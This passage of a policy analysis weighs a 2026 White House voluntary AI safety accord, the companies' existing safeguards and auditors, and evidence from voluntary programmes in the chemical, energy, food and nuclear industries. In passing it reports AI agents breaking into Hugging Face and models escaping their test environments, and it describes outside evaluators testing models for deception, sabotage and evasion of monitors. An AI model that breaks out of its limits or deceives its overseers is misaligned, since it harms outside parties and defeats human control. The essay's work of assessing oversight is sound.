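That could change. The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026, the day after the signing, that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had taken its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, so the timing is a coincidence. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC later demanded marketing material and documents on incidents and safeguards. An investigator would look for a deceptive safety claim by comparing what a company said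 about its safeguards with what it knew about them. But as of 1 October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Eight state attorneys general have separately sued OpenAI under consumer protection law.

The administration has presented these powers as an alternative to new rules. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that would keep out competitors, and that he and Trump both promised to enforce existing law strictly. But deception law punishes companies for false statements, not for being unsafe. A company that promises little faces little legal risk from it, so its lawyers have good reason to prefer weaker words like "aim".

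California's SB 53 avoids part of this problem. It bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer is following its framework, and the state does not have to show that consumers were likely to care. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this. SB 53 meant the group could ask the state's attorney general to act, whereas under the Seoul commitments alone it could only have complained.

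Contracts are another route. A bank that buys access to a model could require the developer to supply an annual auditor's report and reserve the right to cancel if it doesn't. The federal government could ask for the same when it buys AI services. A supplier that lies to the government about meeting such a term risks paying triple damages under the False Claims Act. Raytheon and another company paid $8.4 million in 2025 to settle claims that they had failed to meet cybersecurity requirements in defence contracts.

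Trump has already used federal purchasing to influence models, through a July 2025 order against government use of models with ideological biases. But a large customer can also push for weaker safeguards, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. Procurement terms will therefore strengthen a safety promise only if the buyer wants the company to keep it.

### What the order of events can prove

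Accords and laws often have the same cause, which makes it easy to give accords too much credit. Suppose that accords have no effect on laws, and that the public is alarmed about AI in half of all years. In an alarmed year, there is an 80% chance of an accord and a 40% chance of a law. In a calm year, the chances are 10% and 5%.

Out of 100 years, 45 would have an accord, and about 16 of those (36%) would also have a law. Of the 55 years without an accord, about 6 (11%) would have a law. Laws would be about three times as common in years with an accord, even though accords did nothing to bring them about. The public was clearly alarmed in 2026, after models had broken into outside systems, so a federal law in 2027 would be very weak evidence about the accord's own effect.

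Wording borrowed from an accord is better evidence that the accord influenced a law than timing is. California's legislative findings on voluntary frameworks show that legislators knew about the practice and used it to argue for the law. The findings don't prove that the practice led to the law, because legislators can cite a convenient reason for something they had already decided to do, and State Senator Scott Wiener had tried to pass a similar requirement before the Seoul summit.

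Delay is even harder to prove. If nobody writes a bill because an accord seems sufficient, there are no drafts or votes to examine. The FINRA-style regulator is an unusual case because officials leaked the draft order. Without those leaks, outsiders might have credited the accord with stopping the plan, or never have known about the plan.

If Trump vetoes a frontier safety bill in 2027 and says the accord has made it unnecessary, that would be the most direct evidence yet that accords delay binding law. But he was calling warnings about AI a hoax before the accord existed, so he might have vetoed the bill anyway. If a Republican legislator who supported the FRONTIER Act in July later opposed it because of the accord, that would be more convincing evidence.

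## What the 2026 signatories already did before they signed

Whether or not the White House accord leads to a law, it can be credited only with safety measures that the six signatories did not already have on 29 September 2026. Knowing which measures were missing then does not show how many the accord will add, because a company might adopt them for some other reason or never adopt them.

### The six companies on the day of signing

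In this table, "in place" means the company already did at least part of what the layer describes, and "promised" means it had agreed to do it. A company marked "unconfirmed" may well have had the measure.

| Company | Internal controls | Internal checking team | External auditor or evaluator | Board committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In place | In place | In place, more promised | Unconfirmed |
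| OpenAI | In place | In place | In place, more promised | In place |
| Google | In place | Unconfirmed | In place | Unconfirmed |
| Meta | In place | Unconfirmed | In place | Unconfirmed |
| Nvidia | Promised | Unconfirmed | Promised | Unconfirmed |
| xAI | Promised | Unconfirmed | Promised | Unconfirmed |

All six companies had published a safety framework by then, so each had at least promised some internal controls. There is better evidence for four of them, which 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* names as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, these companies told METR how they used and monitored AI internally and gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text in which a model reasons before it answers.

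Calling the controls "in place" is generous, because they sometimes failed. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed in 2026 that models had reached beyond their test environments, which the accord's first layer is supposed to prevent. In September the companies still had a lot to do to meet this duty, and much of it was engineering work that signing the accord would not complete.

The evidence on internal checking teams is thinner. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a draft of an internal review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, so Anthropic had staff who reviewed them. OpenAI had a Safety Advisory Group, which advises its leaders on whether safeguards are good enough. The accord's signatories promised to "empower" their teams, and a group that only gives advice might fall short of that. Google's framework no longer names the internal councils that oversee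 its decisions.

### Board committees

OpenAI's board set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Sam Altman was a member until that September, when OpenAI made it an independent oversight body under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee can delay a release over safety concerns until the company addresses them. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that it would keep the committee. The accord therefore gives OpenAI's directors one new job, reviewing the company's compliance with it.

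The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. The trust is separate from the board, so it isn't the committee the accord describes.

The other companies may find this layer easy. American stock exchanges require a listed company to have an audit committee of independent directors, so Nvidia, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, already have one. Each could comply by adding AI safety to that committee's duties. Anthropic would also need an audit committee if it went public, as it was planning to do in November 2026. xAI is now part of SpaceX, so its safety reports would presumably go to SpaceX's directors, who also oversee rockets and satellites.

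A committee that already reviews the company's accounts, legal risks and computer security may have little time for reports on model behaviour, and may have no member who can judge them. The accord doesn't require any director to know about AI.

### Nvidia's unusual position

Nvidia mainly makes chips, but it also trains and releases models. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* reported that Nvidia joined the White House commitments in September 2023 alongside seven others, including Adobe and IBM. Nvidia's safety framework followed in early 2025 and set no thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

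An external auditor may well be new for Nvidia, but the auditor would examine Nvidia's models, and the company affects the safety of frontier AI mostly through its chips, because it decides who can buy them and how soon. None of the four layers covers those decisions. If Nvidia hires an auditor by the deadline, one more signatory will have an auditor, but the risk from frontier models may hardly change.

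### Outside evaluators before the accord

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a plan focused on independent audits and robust internal controls. The companies had already done the most work in these two areas.

Outside testing goes back at least to the first White House commitments of July 2023, when Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic promised that independent experts would carry out part of their security testing. O'Brien and Miller pointed out at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology. The 2026 accord does not specify this either.

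*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes METR's early evaluation work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots. It quotes a statement that the evaluators of GPT-4 still needed to test the final version and train it further themselves before they could reliably judge its risks. METR wanted formal arrangements and firm promises of access.

Outside testing then became routine at OpenAI. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outsiders tested whether the model could work alone on long tasks, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory experiments or help with cyberattacks. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, sabotage and hidden pursuit of its own goals. Apollo's *Scheming research* dates that assessment to 9 July 2026, less than three months before the accord.

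All these tests examined models. An outsider who finds that a model can deceive people has learned something about the danger, but not whether the company's monitors would catch the deception, which is mostly what the accord's third layer is about.

Anthropic had gone furthest in letting outsiders check its reasoning. For a pilot review in 2025, it gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR also reviewed part of the company's February 2026 risk report, and for that review Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and shared five passages it had removed from the public version.

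METR's exercise in early 2026 is the best evidence of what Google and Meta already did, because it covered the companies' internal monitoring as well as their models. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, but each company approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and a company that dislikes the findings can decline to take part next time.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in 2026 to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Government Steps Up AI Oversight With New Testing Agreements*. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework for the voluntary federal reviews agreed in August was likely to mirror evaluations already under way.

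### Why companies took new measures in 2026

In the months before the accord, companies adopted several new safety measures, mostly after something had gone wrong. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its work and later began to argue for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AP reported that on the day of the signing, Altman told CNBC the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model".

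Anthropic halted some evaluations and transferred staff after incidents in its own tests. Meta delayed a model without an accord requiring it to, even though Mark Zuckerberg had argued in August against rules that would hold models back. He may have seen a delay that Meta chose as different from one that a regulator imposed.

The most important promise before the accord came on 12 September, when Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access. In an essay that day, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Altman promised that OpenAI would also embed independent evaluators with employee-level access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) attributes Altman's promise to alarm over the Hugging Face attack and to Anthropic's announcement.

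Altman's quick response is some evidence that a company will take more care if its chief rival does too. The two companies did this without a joint text, a president or a signing ceremony. But Altman may also have wanted to repair OpenAI's reputation, and could have made such a promise even if Anthropic had said nothing.

The administration had also been considering a FINRA-style regulator that summer. If the September pledges were partly an attempt to influence its plans, pressure from the government had already led companies to do more before anyone signed. That pressure would partly explain the embedded evaluators, even if the accord's text had no effect on them.

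Because these causes predate the accord, it is easy to give the accord too much credit. On 5 November, five weeks after the signing, METR published Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The study reports that Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and that METR also interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

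This study began weeks before the signing on 29 September, although a count of outside assessments before and after that date would list it among the later ones. The Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the work "began well before and is separate from" the embedded evaluators, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

The study also shows that an outside reviewer can see important findings it isn't able to share with the public. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports METR's statement that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That concern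 is reasonable, but the public has to take METR's word for some of the most important conclusions.

### Hiring an auditor by 31 December

The companies agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. For which of them would this be new? The answer depends on what we count as an auditor. If we treat every unconfirmed arrangement as absent, we get the largest number of companies for which the accord could add one:

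| What counts | Companies that had it or had promised it | Most the accord could add |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders, including governments, test some of its models | All six | 0 |
| Outsiders review its internal monitoring with private information | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | 2 |
| Outsiders work inside the company with employee-level access | Anthropic, OpenAI | 4 |

For Anthropic and OpenAI, the commitment to hire an auditor counts as a repeated promise under all three definitions. The industry had been clamouring to use outside evaluators, as Eastland noted, while officials distrusted them. The accord may therefore have changed the government more than it changed these two companies. If Trump's endorsement makes it safer for a company to work with METR, a comparison with companies' earlier practices would not show that benefit.

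Google and Meta had also let METR look at their internal monitoring, but only for one exercise, so a continuing arrangement could be new for them. Google has signed the EU's code of practice, which calls for outside evaluators with some exceptions. Meta refused to sign it, so Meta has more room than Google to add to its existing commitments.

xAI probably has the most room for a real change. It had agreed to government tests and signed the EU code's safety chapter. But it had also removed from its own framework a promise to let outside teams test its safeguards. If it now hires an auditor to do that, the accord will have reversed a retreat. If it hires someone to read its procedures for two days, the accord will have added almost nothing.

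The employee-level access in the last row goes far beyond what the accord requires. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI can meet the December deadline without offering it, so the accord will probably lead to far fewer than four new arrangements of this kind. Illinois will also require annual audits from 2028, so some of the companies might have hired auditors by then even without the accord.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have set up since

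Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, cited both the company's September pledge and the accord. It announced that Anthropic had started to give METR employee-like access and was working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consultancy Accenture.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly question the redactions without revealing the redacted material.

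Not every evaluator gets METR's terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Either arrangement would satisfy the accord, so METR's access goes well beyond the minimum. The most likely explanation is the September pledge, which specified employee-level access 17 days before the signing.

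METR also doesn't clearly meet the December milestone to "hire" an auditor, because it takes no payment from the companies. Donors fund it, although companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic can still cite Accenture if "hire" is read strictly, but METR has more access.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what they will do:

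- Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire will study models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. It is also due to assess the company's monitoring.
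- Transluce will examine OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave after training.

In ITPro's view, political pressure forced OpenAI to act. It quotes the company as saying that the assessments "also support our commitments" under the accord, and the word "also" suggests that OpenAI had other reasons. California sued OpenAI the same week, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. OpenAI could hardly have negotiated four agreements in response to such a new lawsuit, but it may have expected to be sued.

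Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the programme fell well short of Altman's pledge. Apollo's six-person team will stay for four months, and Transluce's first assessment will last only six weeks. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which Mowshowitz considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

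The assessors are also limited in whom they can talk to and what they can publish. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

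OpenAI said in a statement to NPR, carried by Boise State Public Radio, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. These points are fair for a first attempt. But Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, said he watched outside auditors bargain with the company over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all, since Altman had already promised employee-like access. Balesni may resent his former employer, but he saw the negotiations himself and his complaint is consistent with the published terms.

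OpenAI's board committee is supposed to review the company's compliance by 31 January 2027. If Apollo's four months began with the announcement, they will end in mid-March, about six weeks after that deadline.

On 14 October, METR proposed standards under which developers would allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and would be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms seem closer to these standards than OpenAI's. But each company still chooses its own reviewers, and no public agency has made METR's proposal a rule for all six.

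### Raising the laggards and preventing retreat

Supporters of the accord could reply that it is useful regardless of what the leaders did before signing, because it brings less careful companies up to the leaders' standard and makes it harder for the leaders to weaken their own practices.

Suppose we could score each company's outside oversight from 0 to 10, with two leaders at 7 and four laggards at 1. Raising every laggard to 7 would add 24 points in total. But if a score of 2 is enough to comply with the accord, the laggards need to add only 4 points between them. If the leaders then treat 2 as acceptable and slip from 7 to 5, they together lose 4 points, which cancels the gain.

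A lagging company has caught up before. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that SaferAI had given Google DeepMind twice Meta's score for risk management in October 2024, but that Meta was ahead by July 2025. In between, Meta had published its first safety framework, just before the deadline it had accepted at Seoul. The Seoul accord is a likely reason for much of Meta's improvement, although SaferAI was scoring the companies' documents rather than their conduct.

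A more precise accord would be more likely to get the companies that lag behind to improve. Even under this one, journalists can ask Meta or xAI why its auditor has less access than METR has at Anthropic. Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, might find that question embarrassing. They could truthfully answer that the accord doesn't require the same access, but that would look bad.

The accord could matter even for a company that already does everything in it, by making the company less likely to stop. Suppose there was a 30% chance that OpenAI would end its outside assessments in 2027, and the accord reduced this to 20%. The accord would then have an effect even though OpenAI adopted nothing new. The upper limits in the table of auditors therefore apply only to new arrangements.

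OpenAI's programme is an early test of this. Critics could say exactly how it fell short because Altman had promised "employee-like access", which they could compare with the published terms. The accord specifies no level of access, so it could not have supported that complaint. Altman's individual pledge therefore made it harder for OpenAI to retreat than the joint promise did.

The accord may even have made this retreat easier, because it gave OpenAI a weaker promise that it could say it had kept. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented its programme as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI might have offered the same terms without the accord, since Reuters reported in October that both it and Anthropic had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. But it would then have had to justify those terms against the September pledge alone.

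## Measured effects of voluntary programmes in other industries

OpenAI was under so many pressures in late 2026 that nobody can say what it would have done without the accord. Researchers have better evidence on voluntary programmes in older industries. In the American chemical industry, they can compare more than a hundred firms that joined a programme with over a thousand that did not, using a decade or more of data on pollution and accidents that both groups had to report to the government.

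### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so accidents at careless firms also hurt the reputations of careful ones. In 1989 the industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made all its members adopt a programme called Responsible Care.

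*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme accepted ten principles and six codes with over 100 management practices, but the codes set no targets for pollution or safety. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", and a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result.

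The association could expel a firm that ignored the codes but had never done so, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

Like Responsible Care, the White House accord focuses on process, lets each company set its own standards and imposes no penalties. But since 1987, federal law has required American factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, whether or not they belong to any programme. Nobody could have tested Responsible Care without these reports, and AI has no equivalent.

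### Did members clean up faster?

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Responsible Care had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and its members owned about a third of the plants.

A large pesticide factory will usually pollute more than a small paint factory, however well its managers run it. King and Lenox therefore weighted each chemical by how toxic it is and estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. If similar plants emitted 10 units and one emitted 14, that plant was 4 units worse than expected. They then measured how quickly each firm's plants improved on this scale.

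The firms that joined the programme tended to be larger and better known than other firms, and they polluted more than expected for their size and type. After 1990 they also improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant, though few firms joined or left in those years, so this test had little data. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not helped members improve faster than others.

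The chemical industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but members of Responsible Care improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members sped up. The members' part in the fall is therefore not proof that the programme worked.

One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the programme drew attention to the firms outside it, which then cleaned up. In that case, subtracting the non-members' progress would hide a real benefit, as in the made-up example of the auditors. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others, which made them look dirtier than they were.

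### Correcting for who joined

Selection could bias this comparison in either direction. The programme would look worse than it is if firms joined to get help because they found it hard to cut pollution, and better than it is if they joined to get credit for cuts they already planned.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to solve this with instrumental variables. An instrument is something that makes a firm more likely to join but has no other connection to pollution at the plant being studied. One of their instruments was whether the firm already belonged to the trade association before the association introduced Responsible Care. Such a firm had probably joined for the lobbying and publicity, and then had to accept the new programme to remain a member.

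Suppose that 80% of plants whose owners were already in the association join Responsible Care, compared with 20% of otherwise similar plants. If the first group pollutes 3% more on average, that difference must come from the 60-point gap in membership, so the estimated effect of joining is 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5% more pollution. The estimate does not directly compare firms that chose to join with firms that chose not to.

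Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also used the circumstances of a firm's other plants. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft of their study, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company, but the pressure doesn't directly affect Dow's plant in Louisiana. This assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey doesn't help it in Louisiana, which is questionable, since a company that finds a cleaner solvent can use it at several plants.

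In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, a study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, raised toxicity-weighted pollution at members' plants by 15.9% on average. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase was equal to nearly four years of that decline.

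The published estimate is that Responsible Care increased pollution intensity by 15.1%. The draft, which used a smaller sample, put the effect on pollution per worker between a 2% reduction and a 12% increase, a range that excludes the published figure. The claim that Responsible Care made pollution worse therefore depends a good deal on the choice of sample and method. But neither version supports the idea that it reduced pollution by much.

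### Accidents

The same two researchers got a very different result for accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 of these accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69.3%.

In the slides for Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Responsible Care members' plants had more accidents than other plants, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12. The estimated reduction in accidents from membership appears only after correcting for which firms chose to join. The instrument used for this correction was how much of a firm's pollution already fell under strict federal rules on hazardous air pollutants. A firm that had to cut these pollutants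 anyway could join Responsible Care at little extra cost, but filtering the air that leaves a plant should not by itself prevent accidents inside it.

There is reason to doubt the size of the effect, because the model implies that members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year without the programme, almost four times the actual rate at non-members' plants. Members' plants may well be more dangerous, but that is a very large difference to infer from one instrument.

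The estimates also conflict. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran ran a separate analysis of the 212 accidents, out of 304 in their data, that were connected with chemical processes or with breaches of Responsible Care's codes. For this group, their model predicts 6.70 accidents per 100 member plants without the programme. That figure and the 4.31 for all accidents cannot both be right, because the wider group includes every accident in the narrower one.

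A second method, which matched Responsible Care members' plants with non-members' plants that had similar recorded characteristics, gave a much smaller estimate of 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants a year. Matching can miss differences that nobody recorded, but this estimate is easier to believe. That reduction would still be worth about $180 million a year. The study's main results are significant only at the 10% level, a fairly weak standard, and it found no significant effect on fatal accidents. Responsible Care probably reduced accidents, but perhaps by far less than 69%.

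Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the programme reduced accidents but not pollution because preventing accidents costs firms less and saves them more. An accident can lead to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and managers can prevent many accidents by focusing more on safety. A chief executive who has to sign an annual report and face other chief executives at regional meetings is more likely to focus on it. Cutting toxic emissions usually requires new equipment, and some of the chemicals were not regulated, so a firm could spend a lot and gain very little.

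The two goals make a useful comparison because they shared the same members, annual reports and lack of penalties. If the results are right, a weak programme can still help when firms have been neglecting something in their own interest, but it does much less when the benefits go to other people.

### Adding outside auditors

In 2000 King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation might need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". The industry changed the programme soon afterwards. In 2002 The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* quoted an industry representative as saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes. From 2005, members also had to have independent auditors certify their management systems, with the first audits due by the end of 2007.

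Studies of third-party certification are probably the closest test of what the White House accord's external auditors might achieve. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions from 821 plants owned by members and non-members from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on their frequency or severity.

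*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early draft of the emissions study, shows how a simple comparison could easily have led to the opposite conclusion. Certified plants cut their emissions by about 58,000 pounds more than other plants, a statistically significant difference. But they also emitted much more to begin with, and measured as a percentage, they did no better than the others. For example, a plant that goes from 200,000 pounds to 150,000 cuts 30,000 pounds more than one that goes from 80,000 to 60,000, although both cut 25%.

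One possible reason the auditors made so little difference is that they certified that a firm had a system for setting goals and checking progress, not that its emissions were low. An auditor who checks only whether an AI company's controls are "operating as intended" would have a similarly limited job.

Vidovic and colleagues cite an estimate that government rules covered 75% of Responsible Care's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. Auditors who arrived in 2005 were therefore partly checking things the law already required.

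Certification may also have needed more time. The draft contains some signs of an effect in 2009 and 2010, but a recession was disrupting production then, and one or two good years could easily be chance.

Audits appear to have worked better under the environmental standard ISO 14001 than under Responsible Care. Two studies, one by Potoski and Prakash and the other by Toffel, found that certified plants reduced pollution more than uncertified ones. The certified plants had chosen to seek certification, whereas Responsible Care required it of every member, including reluctant ones. Both studies tried to correct for this self-selection, but an eager firm may still benefit more from an audit than a firm that only wants to keep its membership.

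### Early and late joiners of Climate Challenge

Members of a programme can also respond differently, which an average does not show. In the 1990s the US Department of Energy sponsored Climate Challenge, a programme in which electricity companies volunteered to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2010), in *Voluntary agreements to improve environmental quality*, found that companies that joined early were more likely to cooperate substantively, while late joiners were more likely to cooperate only symbolically, taking credit for membership without making much effort.

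If a programme's ten early joiners cut their emissions by 10%, its ten late joiners by 2% and non-members by 6%, members and non-members would both average 6%. Comparing the two groups would suggest that the programme did nothing, even though early joiners cut more than non-members and late joiners cut less.

This supports the prediction that late joiners do less than founders, and fits the lower scores of the AI companies that published safety frameworks after Seoul. It doesn't prove that the early joiners did more because of Climate Challenge, since the most willing companies may have signed first. All six signatories of the White House accord signed on the same day, so signing dates can't yet show which companies are serious.

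### England's Responsibility Deal

In March 2011 the UK's Department of Health launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal. Food companies, pub chains, retailers and other organisations in England signed pledges on diet, alcohol, exercise and health at work. By January 2015 the deal had 753 signatories, which were supposed to publish plans for meeting their pledges and then report on progress.

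In *Has a public–private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England?*, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015) read the companies' plans and progress reports and judged whether each action was already under way regardless of the partnership. They judged that 37% of the actions clearly were and another 37% possibly were. This method doesn't need a comparison group, and researchers could apply it to an AI accord straight away.

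The remaining 26% did not seem to have started already. If all the "possible" cases were new, the share would rise to 63%. But an action that began after a company signed could have had another cause, such as customers wanting less salt. The figures could also understate the deal's effect, because a company may have started early when it heard that the deal was coming.

In *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015) evaluated the alcohol pledges that organisations signed under this voluntary deal. They judged that 65% of the organisations had pledged actions to which they already appeared committed, and thought the deal was unlikely to have done much to reduce drinking.

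The evaluators also struggled to tell how well companies had carried out the food pledges, because progress reports were sparse and inconsistent. Just Food reported that Susan Jebb, the Oxford professor who chaired the deal's food network, welcomed the evaluation but remained optimistic about what the deal was achieving and could still achieve. She had a stake in its success, but a voluntary deal can be useful if it keeps companies from dropping what they have started, which the evaluators' method would not detect.

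Evaluators of an AI accord could ask each company for the date it approved a measure, the measure's budget and any internal document giving the reason for it. With that evidence, they would have to guess much less than Knai and colleagues did.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The most encouraging case is American nuclear power. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the companies that ran the country's reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute sends teams that include experienced staff from other companies to inspect and grade every plant. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with all the others, and a poor grade can raise a company's premiums with the industry's mutual insurer.

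Joseph Rees argued in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* that the institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The title means that another serious accident anywhere could have shut down the whole industry, so every company had a reason to care about the worst-run plant.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, could close a plant. Rees called it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that the institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission then made its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. The institute could not close a plant itself, but an operator that ignored its inspectors had good reason to worry that the commission would find out.

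The evidence for this success is weaker than the evidence for Responsible Care's failure to cut pollution. Every company with a nuclear plant joined the institute, so there were no non-members to compare them with. The commission also tightened its rules after the accident, and operators gained experience. Rees's close study of how the institute worked makes his explanation plausible, but nobody can say how much safer its inspections made the plants. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this lack of non-members is typical of concentrated industries, where almost every firm tends to join at the same time.

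### Which conditions seem to matter

| Programme | Who checked | Penalty | Pressure from government | What members promised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The firm itself | Expulsion, never used | Fear of new rules after Bhopal | Management practices | No sign of less pollution; probably fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Outside auditors | Loss of membership | Law covered most of the original activities | A certified management system | No detectable effect of certification |
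| Climate Challenge | The company's own reports | None | Differed between companies | Each company's own measures | Early joiners did more than late ones |
| Responsibility Deal | The company's own reports | None | Weak | Pledges that were often loose | Most actions clearly or possibly under way already |
| Nuclear institute | Industry inspectors | Insurance costs, report to regulator | Regulator could close a plant | Pass regular inspections | Probably safer, but no comparison group |

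The nuclear institute had the closest monitoring, the most serious penalties and the strongest regulator, so the table alone cannot separate their effects. The 2005 change to Responsible Care is more informative because it mainly added monitoring. It had no detectable effect on emissions or accidents. Monitoring therefore seems to have little effect by itself if it concerns paperwork and a bad result has no consequences for the firm.

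The Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* lists three features of effective programmes. They rely on pressure from governments or campaign groups to discipline members, have impartial checks, often by third parties, and provide a forum for revising the rules. The White House accord provides a forum through its promise of regular meetings, and may get impartial checks, depending on the auditors. Outside pressure depends on what Congress, the states and the task force do.

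A threat from government also has to be believable. *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements* compares agreements on pollution in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France. Firms and regulators carried out such agreements where regulators could credibly commit to their goals. This was harder in countries where power is fragmented and many groups can influence policy. Power over American AI policy was fragmented in 2026, when the president, Congress and the states wanted different things.

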